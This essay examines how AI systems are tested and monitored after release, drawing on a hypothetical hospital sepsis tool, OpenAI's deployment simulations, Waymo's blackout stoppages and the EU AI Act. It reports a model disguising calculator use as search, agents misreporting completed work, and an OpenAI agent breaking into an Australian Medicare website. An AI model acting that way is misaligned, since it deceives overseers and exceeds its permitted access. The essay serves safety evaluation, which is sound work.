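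According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times that. The worst error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Underestimating a rate like this could lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

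Most of the large errors arose because the simulation differed from the real service, for example in how tools behaved. Williams and colleagues showed this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The replays should have reproduced the model's real rates but often didn't. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering could remove much of the problem, but a change in how people use the product would still cause errors.

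Replayed conversations also contain few signs that they are tests. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, classified 5.1% of the replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of traditional tests.

According to OpenAI, the method can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, so developers still need deliberate attacks and targeted tests for the most dangerous behaviour.

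### Public data and agents

Outsiders can't normally see private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a surprisingly small increase for data that old. An outside auditor could use such data to find out roughly which failures are common.

The average hides a serious weakness, because errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents, such as misreporting completed work (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*). Most WildChat conversations are short, and about two thirds of those sampled had no more than two user messages.

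Agents are hard to simulate even with private data. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Developers also can't let an untested agent repeat those actions on live systems, because it might cause the damage they are trying to predict.

OpenAI addressed this by having a second model simulate the tools' replies. In a trial based on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, the second model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool replies, and read-only connections to other services. A judging model then tried to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook simulated sessions for real ones 11.6% of the time when the second model lacked these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

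That is strong evidence of realism, although the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4 and may have had the same blind spots. Misbehaviour rates in the simulation were also close to those in the real sessions.

The hospital could use the same approach before replacing the model that summarises its sepsis procedure. It could replay last year's requests and have a doctor check a sample of the new summaries. This would improve its estimate of P(failure), but it would not show whether nurses notice a wrong dose, since no nurse would read the replayed summaries while caring for a patient.

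### What standards and the law require

Once the hospital and its supplier have estimated the remaining risk, somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, sets no numerical limit. It requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk in advance, compare each residual risk with those criteria, and evaluate the overall residual risk. If a risk doesn't meet the criteria and further controls aren't practicable, the manufacturer can still argue that the medical benefit outweighs it. The manufacturer must tell users about significant residual risks.

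UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, sets no such limit either. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. It also lists subjects the argument must cover and requires an independent assessment.

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires that the residual risk from each hazard of a high-risk AI system, and the system's overall residual risk, be "judged to be acceptable" (as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Providers must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those they cannot eliminate. They must also give users information.

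The separate judgement about overall risk matters because small risks add up. If the hospital's 40 listed failure modes each harm up to five patients a year, any one of them might be acceptable on its own, but together they could harm 200 a year.

In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2022) describes Article 9 of the draft law as a backup. A provider may meet all the other requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight, and still have dangerous risks to find and reduce. The Act doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects this question to proportionality and to the safety regulation principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that principle, the supplier couldn't refuse a cheap fix that prevents 50 late treatments a year just because the tool already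 meets its target.

These duties do not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the dates are now:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, as listed in Annex I

The sepsis tool would most likely fall under the later date, because Annex I includes medical devices. The EU postponed the rules in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. The amendment also allows the European Commission to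 limit some of the Act's requirements for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection.

### Linking failures, controls, tests and doubts

A safety case shows why somebody believes that the remaining risk is acceptable. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. For the hospital, part of the case could look like this:

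| Failure mode | Control | Test | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results stop | Automatic message to ward phones | Message arrived in all 300 interruptions | Nobody tested a broken network switch, which could also stop the message |
| Alert stops when a pharmacist opens the record | Alert continues until the responsible nurse confirms it | Alert continued in all 50 trials | Up to 6% of alerts could still stop, and a nurse may confirm without going to the patient |
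| Tool misses a patient on the fever-suppressing drug | Extra nurse checks | Nurses caught 18 of 30 simulated cases in time | The true share could be little more than 40% |

The table still needs an argument connecting each test to the claim it supports. For the last row, the hospital would have to explain why nurses on a busy ward should do as well as they did in a simulation. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published outline of a safety case for advanced AI because it gives no reasoning to connect its evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

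More broadly, they object that AI developers tend to write safety cases at the end of development, to show that tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft, they say, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because test flights didn't crash. A safety case should therefore begin with the design and continue until the system goes out of use. Otherwise, it can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

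Srivastava's procedure includes several rules against this. The hospital must set its limit before the test, and a claim counts as supported only if the upper bound on the failure rate is within that limit. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure support a limit of 1 failure in 1,000, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 remains unresolved, which doesn't mean the system is safe. The hospital can count a control as reducing the risk of a severe harm only after measuring how well the control works. Every approval has an expiry date and a named person responsible for it.

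The possible decisions are to deploy the system, restrict it, refer the decision upwards, fix the problem and test again, or stop. A restriction has to block the route to a severe harm, not just reduce the number of people exposed. If the tool can attach alerts to the wrong record, using it on only one ward would still endanger the patients there. A separate program that checks the patient's identity would be a better restriction. Srivastava hasn't tested whether the procedure leads to better decisions, and notes that a badly tested system could satisfy every rule.

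### Should numbers or judgement decide?

Numerical limits are hard to explain away. OpenAI wrote down an estimate of how often calculator hacking would occur before looking at the outcome, so it could discover that the estimate was 21 times too low. If it had only argued that the behaviour would be "rare", both the estimated 1.7 and the observed 35.2 cases per 100,000 might have seemed to confirm it.

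Safety arguments are vulnerable to wishful thinking, because someone whose task is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for support. Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection from Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This answers the objection only if the people writing the case also look for evidence against their conclusion, and if someone with the power to reject the case reviews it.

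Numerical estimates, however, cover only what somebody has counted. The estimate of 600 patients of unseen kinds depends on how the hospital defines a kind, and the hospital has to use judgement to choose that definition. Deciding whether test patients resemble future ones also takes some judgement.

The most defensible rule is that a good argument should be enough to delay approval even when the measured risk is within the limit, but a persuasive argument should not be enough to approve a system whose measured risk exceeds it. The expert testers' unease about GPT-4o, for example, should have been enough to delay its approval. This rule will sometimes hold back a useful system, and the hospital should count the lost benefit to patients as a harm.

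Judgement is also necessary when a system helps most people and harms a few. Suppose the nurses rely on the tool and catch 40% of its misses, so that late treatments fall from 300 a year to 240. But among the 100 sepsis patients on the fever-suppressing drug, late treatments rise from 50 to 63, because the tool misses 90 of these patients and nurses no longer check them as carefully. The expected loss is lower, but the hospital still has to decide whether it may put these patients in more danger to benefit the others. It could avoid much of the conflict by marking their records to show that the lack of an alert means nothing, and by measuring whether nurses then check them as often as before.

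## Gaps in daily operation that tests leave out

Before release, testers usually try one version of a system under fixed conditions. In daily use the conditions change, often without anybody touching the model. For the sepsis tool, the differences might look like this:

| Condition | In the test | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | A full team that knows about the test | A night shift with two temporary nurses |
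| Workload | One case at a time | Five alerts in ten minutes |
| Connected systems | A copy of the laboratory feed that always works | A feed that slows down when the network is busy |
| Permissions | A test account that can't change real records | An account that has gained rights with each new feature |
| Supplier's version | The version under test | Whatever version the supplier runs that week |
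| Reporting | The tester writes straight to the developer | A nurse mentions a problem to a colleague, who may or may not pass it on |

Holding test conditions fixed makes failures easier to trace, because only one thing changes at a time. But the results then apply only to those conditions.

### Reviewers under load

Many AI-assisted systems rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a tool's output too much, can lead a nurse to confirm a wrong order or assume that a patient without an alert is well. Alert fatigue has the opposite effect, because after too many false alarms people start to ignore the correct ones too.

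The tool's 80% detection rate counts alerts, but an alert helps only if somebody acts on it:

share of sepsis patients helped = share flagged × share of correct alerts that staff act on

If busy nurses ignore 30% of correct alerts, the result is 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%. Testing the model alone can't reveal this loss.

Hospitals can easily count how many alerts their staff dismiss, but the figure is hard to interpret. If a third of the patients without sepsis set off an alert, the tool gives 16,000 false alerts a year and 1,600 correct ones. Nurses with perfect judgement would dismiss all the false alerts, which make up 91% of the total. Nurses who dismissed 91% of alerts at random would act on only about 145 of the 1,600 correct ones. To tell these cases apart, the hospital has to compare dismissed alerts with later diagnoses.

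Microsoft's red team found that approval steps also weaken under load. If a nurse needs two minutes to check an order properly and 40 orders arrive in an hour, the checks would take 80 minutes, so the nurse has to check less carefully or let orders wait.

### Fallbacks that run out of capacity

A fallback is whatever takes over when the normal arrangement fails, and it is often a person. Suppose one nurse answers questions that the tool can't settle and can deal with 20 an hour. If questions arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula gives the average time from question to answer, in hours:

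average time = 1 / (capacity per hour − questions per hour)

When 10 questions arrive an hour, the average time to an answer is six minutes. At 18 an hour it is half an hour, and at 19 it is an hour. Above 20, the queue grows until the surge ends. If 50 questions an hour arrive for two hours, about 60 are still waiting at the end, and the last of them waits three hours. Once the rate returns to 10 an hour, the nurse needs another six hours to clear the queue. A tester who sent one question at a time would record an average of three minutes.

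A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 overloaded a fallback of this kind. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that the move is safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that they created a backlog.

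Waymo cars stopped in the road while they waited for an answer. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 were stuck for at least two minutes, and that one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's first-responder hotline. Dispatchers called that hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, says at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand.

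The 1,500 figure probably counts stoppages rather than separate cars, since 1,500 cars would be half of Waymo's national fleet of about 3,000. The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 stoppages. By either count, the cars made more than four successful crossings for every stoppage. That rate might have passed a test that scored one crossing at a time, but much of the harm came from so many cars stopping at once.

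The power cut increased demand for the fallback and also weakened it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline, so the emergency services could not quickly report stalled cars when they needed to. Some cars blocked others. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate problem.

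Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and that the approach worked in smaller outages. Those successes were weak evidence that it would work in a large outage, because the number of simultaneous requests grows with the fleet and the area affected. In March 2026 the company had 70 remote operators for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

Waymo has since updated its cars with information about power cuts to help them cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It has also given hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by urgency. At a city hearing, its representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have more capacity for a surge, so outsiders can't judge whether these changes are enough. A California law requires that, from July 2026, first responders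 be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo's cars stalled again in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. They were caught in gridlock after a fireworks display, and several ran out of charge. The cause was different this time, so the incident doesn't prove that the remedy for power cuts failed, but it does suggest that an inventory needs a row for "many cars stop at once", whatever the cause, as well as one for dark signals. In an analysis carried by LexisNexis, Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly argues that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should require proof that the response to an earthquake would be better.

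The hospital can check its fallback with a short calculation. Suppose its outage plan requires nurses to examine all 300 patients on the wards every hour, at five minutes each. That is 25 hours of work every hour, so the plan needs 25 nurses who do nothing else.

### Late reports and the Medicare breach

Pre-release tests rarely measure how long a problem takes to reach somebody who can act on it. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried to get non-public data from one government agency and failed, then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next from emails and text messages released in parliament:

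| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the website | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| Prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | About 19 September | 92 |

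OpenAI wrote that it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. The agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was extremely concerned by the breach, according to NPR's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, and now believes it is better to give partial information early. This accounts for the 29 days between the internal record and the email. Faster notice wouldn't have shortened the first 54 days, which passed before OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, which it found in a later review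 of billions of agent runs. By October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for similar incidents, and had notified over 100 organisations.

The Australian side also lost time. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the email, so the agency could not have relied on its own monitoring.

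Late reporting is also common where no AI is involved. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes a government audit of how Services Australia reported its own data breaches to the privacy regulator. Of 165 reports over seven years, 117 (71%) arrived at least 50 days after the agency learned of the breach.

The law may not require a report. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like these. OpenAI was preparing a voluntary reporting scheme. Australia is considering a compulsory one, which OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome.

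The breach also shows why testers need to examine an agent's permissions as well as its answers. If the agent's findings on medical spending were accurate, a test that checked only the final answer would have passed it. Srivastava recommends comparing every action with a declared list of permitted tools and resources, and grading it by how hard it would be to reverse. Actions above a chosen grade would need a person's approval.

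Delays in reporting a fault directly affect the hospital. If a faulty update sends four alerts a day to the wrong phone and the nurses' complaint takes nine days to reach the supplier, 36 alerts will have gone to the wrong phone by then. The hospital should agree with the supplier on a contact who is available at night, and on who may switch the tool off before anyone knows the cause.

### When test evidence expires

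A test result describes the configuration that somebody tested. Pan and colleagues advise documenting every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects, because the old evidence may no longer hold. In practice, a team needs a list that connects each result to the things it depends on. Srivastava proposes a register that records the configuration, the operating conditions, the date, an owner, an expiry date and the changes that trigger a retest. The hospital's might contain these entries:

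| Evidence | Configuration tested | Expires after | Retest if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags 80% of sepsis cases | Model version 4, present laboratory machines, adult wards | 12 months | The model or a laboratory machine changes, or a new kind of ward joins |
| Outage message arrived in all 300 interruptions | Present phones, network and alerting software | 6 months | Any of the three changes |
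| Nurses caught 18 of 30 simulated cases | Present staffing and alert screen | 6 months | Staffing falls or the screen changes |
| Summaries of the sepsis procedure give the right dose | Present language model, prompt and document archive | 3 months | Any of the three changes, including a new edition of the procedure |

The expiry date covers unannounced changes, such as drift in the patient mix or a slow loss of staff skill. Under Srivastava's rules, approval to use a system can't last longer than the evidence it depends on.

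Retesting everything after every change would be too expensive, and teams would soon stop doing it. Srivastava's default rules therefore take into account the size of the change and how strongly the evidence depends on the part that changed:

| How strongly the evidence depends on the part | Very small change | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Evidence no longer valid |
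| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still applies. If a retest is due, the system can stay in use until a deadline, but the old result can't justify using it more widely. For example, if the supplier replaces the sepsis model, the 80% detection rate is no longer valid. The nurses' result needs a retest, because their vigilance depends partly on which patients the tool flags. The result for the outage message still stands, because the message doesn't use the model.

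These rules can fail because somebody has to judge the size of a change before knowing its effects, and that judgement can be badly wrong. In August 2025, for example, a routine server change at Anthropic made a minor routing error much worse. A team can also overlook a dependency. Srivastava partly addresses this by requiring a retest of evidence with no listed dependencies after anything larger than a very small change.

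Small changes also add up. If each of 20 updates lowers the detection rate by half a percentage point, the total loss is ten points, even though no single update was large enough to trigger a retest. Srivastava lets each organisation set its own limit on accumulated changes. The hospital could repeat its main test after every fifth update. The register is an untested proposal, illustrated with an invented refund agent, so nobody knows yet how much work it would take to maintain one for a large system.

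### From an incident to a new test

Reliability engineers call the process of learning from incidents a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. Suppose a nurse at the hospital swaps shifts with a colleague and goes home, and an alert for one of the ward's patients goes to the absent nurse's phone. The process could run like this:

1. **Report.** The nurse in charge records the time, the patient, the phone that received the alert and the software version.
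2. **Contain and classify.** The hospital starts sending every alert to a second phone. It classes the incident as a failure between two systems that could delay treatment.
3. **Find the cause.** A technician swaps two nurses in a test rota and reproduces the failure. The alerting software reads the rota only at midnight.
4. **Correct.** The software now reads the rota every five minutes.
5. **Update the inventory.** The team adds the failure mode "alert goes to a nurse who is off duty" and the swapped-rota test. It also reviews its older evidence on alert delivery, since none of those tests involved a swap.
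6. **Check the correction.** Somebody who did not write the correction repeats the swap, and the hospital keeps counting misdirected alerts.

The last two steps are easy to skip, because by then the immediate problem seems over. Under Srivastava's version of the process, a team can't claim to have learned from an incident until it has changed at least one thing in its evaluation. For severe harms, the people who check a correction must not be the ones who made it. A correction also changes the system, so it can make other evidence out of date. If reading the rota every five minutes slows the alerting software, for instance, the hospital needs to measure again how quickly alerts arrive.

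Investigators can find the cause of a failure only if the records are detailed enough. Pan and colleagues recommend that an agent's log link each task to the configuration, the information retrieved, the tools used, the permissions checked, any human intervention and the effects outside the system. The log also needs to record how much the system was used so the team can calculate failure rates.

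### Counting events per unit of use

Suppose the hospital counted 12 misdirected alerts before the correction and 4 afterwards. That looks like a large improvement, but the periods may differ in length:

rate = events / use

If the tool gave 6,000 alerts in the first period and 4,000 in the second, the rate fell from 2 to 1 event per 1,000 alerts, or from 12 events to 4. With no real improvement, the second period, which had 40% of the alerts, would have had 6.4 of the 16 events on average, and 4 or fewer about 17% of the time. The evidence that the correction worked is therefore weak.

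A clean record is stronger evidence when it covers more alerts. By the rule of three, if none of 1,500 alerts is misdirected, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below the old 2 per 1,000. It reaches 1,500 alerts in a month. If the failure had been ten times rarer, the same check would take ten months. For rare failures, repeating the swapped-rota test is much faster than waiting for enough alerts.

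Events also tend to cluster, which makes a trend look more certain than it is. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements, meaning occasions when a self-driving test car left autonomous mode, from four companies in California between December 2017 and November 2019. For each company they modelled the number in month t as:

expected events = miles driven × e^(α + β × t)

A negative β means that disengagements per mile are falling. Waymo's estimate was −0.021, a fall of about 2% a month. If the events were independent, the standard error would be 0.011, and the decline would be close to statistically significant. But the monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would produce (2.03 times), so the standard error has to grow by the square root of that number:

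0.011 × √2.03 ≈ 0.016

The 95% range for β then runs from about −0.052 to 0.010, or from a 5% monthly fall to a 1% monthly rise. For Cruise and Pony AI, the decline remained after the same correction. In the hospital, one outdated rota could misdirect five alerts in a night, which would count as five events but provide little more evidence than one.

A rate per unit of use also doesn't show how many failures happen at once. Waymo's stoppages in the blackout would have caused far less trouble if they had been spread over a year, even with the same rate per mile. The hospital should therefore record the number of failures in its worst hour as well as its average rate.

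### Drills, planted errors and rollback

Many of these gaps are cheap to test once a system is in use. The hospital could run the following exercises, each with extra staff standing by:

| Exercise | What the team does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier outage | Blocks access to the tool on one ward for an hour | Time until nurses start manual checks, and patients checked late |
| Partial loss of data | Stops one laboratory machine's results while the others continue | Whether anybody notices |
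| Surge | Sends 100 marked test alerts in ten minutes | Longest wait for an answer |
| Night-time report | Reports an invented fault at 3 a.m. on a Sunday | Time until somebody who can switch off the tool reads it |
| Planted errors | Mixes wrong orders with the real ones | Share that nurses catch |
| Rollback | Puts a weakened version on a test ward and asks staff to restore the old one | Time until a correct alert reaches a phone |

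Cutting off part of the laboratory feed is more likely to reveal something new than the obvious test of switching it all off. The hospital's automatic message goes out only if no results have arrived for ten minutes, so if one machine fails while the others keep sending, no message goes out and the tool works without some of its data. Srivastava recommends testing controls under partial outages, heavy load and failure of the monitoring itself.

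A supplier outage is a realistic scenario. *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), from the OECD's incident monitor, describes one in which users in several parts of the world lost access to both services. Any organisation that relied on them could have compared what its staff did that day with what its outage plan assumed.

Srivastava doesn't count a human reviewer as a control until someone has measured how well the reviewer catches planted errors at a realistic workload. The measurement should also cover how often reviewers wrongly reject correct output, how quickly they report a problem, and whether they have the authority to stop it, because a reviewer who can't block or reverse an action isn't a control.

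Suppose the hospital plants 30 wrong blood-test orders on quiet shifts and 30 on busy ones, and nurses catch 18 on the quiet shifts and 9 on the busy ones. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 4% of the time, so workload probably matters. The hospital should therefore use the 30% catch rate when estimating risk on busy shifts. The laboratory's software has to recognise the planted orders and discard them so no patient gives blood needlessly. The team should also spread the planted orders over several weeks, because nurses who keep finding errors will look harder than usual. Srivastava warns that these measurements are costly and that people can game them.

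A rollback exercise tests a chain of steps, and the chance that the whole chain works is a product:

P(contained) = P(detected) × P(staff act in time, once detected) × P(the action works, if in time)

Suppose the hospital detects 90% of faulty updates, staff start restoring the old version in time in half of those cases, and the restoration works 95% of the time. The hospital then contains about 43% of faulty updates (0.90 × 0.50 × 0.95). Perfect detection would raise this to only 48%, while acting in time in 90% of cases would raise it to 77%. Without the exercise, the hospital might have spent its money on better monitoring.

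Pan and colleagues cite studies suggesting that good monitoring can support a rapid rollback, although it remains hard to work out from an agent's logs what kind of fault occurred and where. Because time is short and the cause is often unclear at first, staff need permission to restore the old version before anyone has explained the failure. They also need to check that the old version works, since the new one may have changed stored records to a format the old one can't read.

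There is limited evidence that such exercises find faults. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which Tan and colleagues deliberately disrupted the web connections that agents depend on. Reliability depended on the software around the agent as well as on the model, which tests of the model alone would have missed. Srivastava has proposed a study of whether independent testers find failures that a team's own assessment misses, but nobody has run it.

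A few successful drills also prove little. If staff intervene in time in all ten drills, the true success rate could still be as low as 69%, by the 95% interval that Srivastava uses. Staff will also do better in drills they expect than in a real emergency. Failed drills are more informative, because even one shows the hospital something it can correct before the next power cut.
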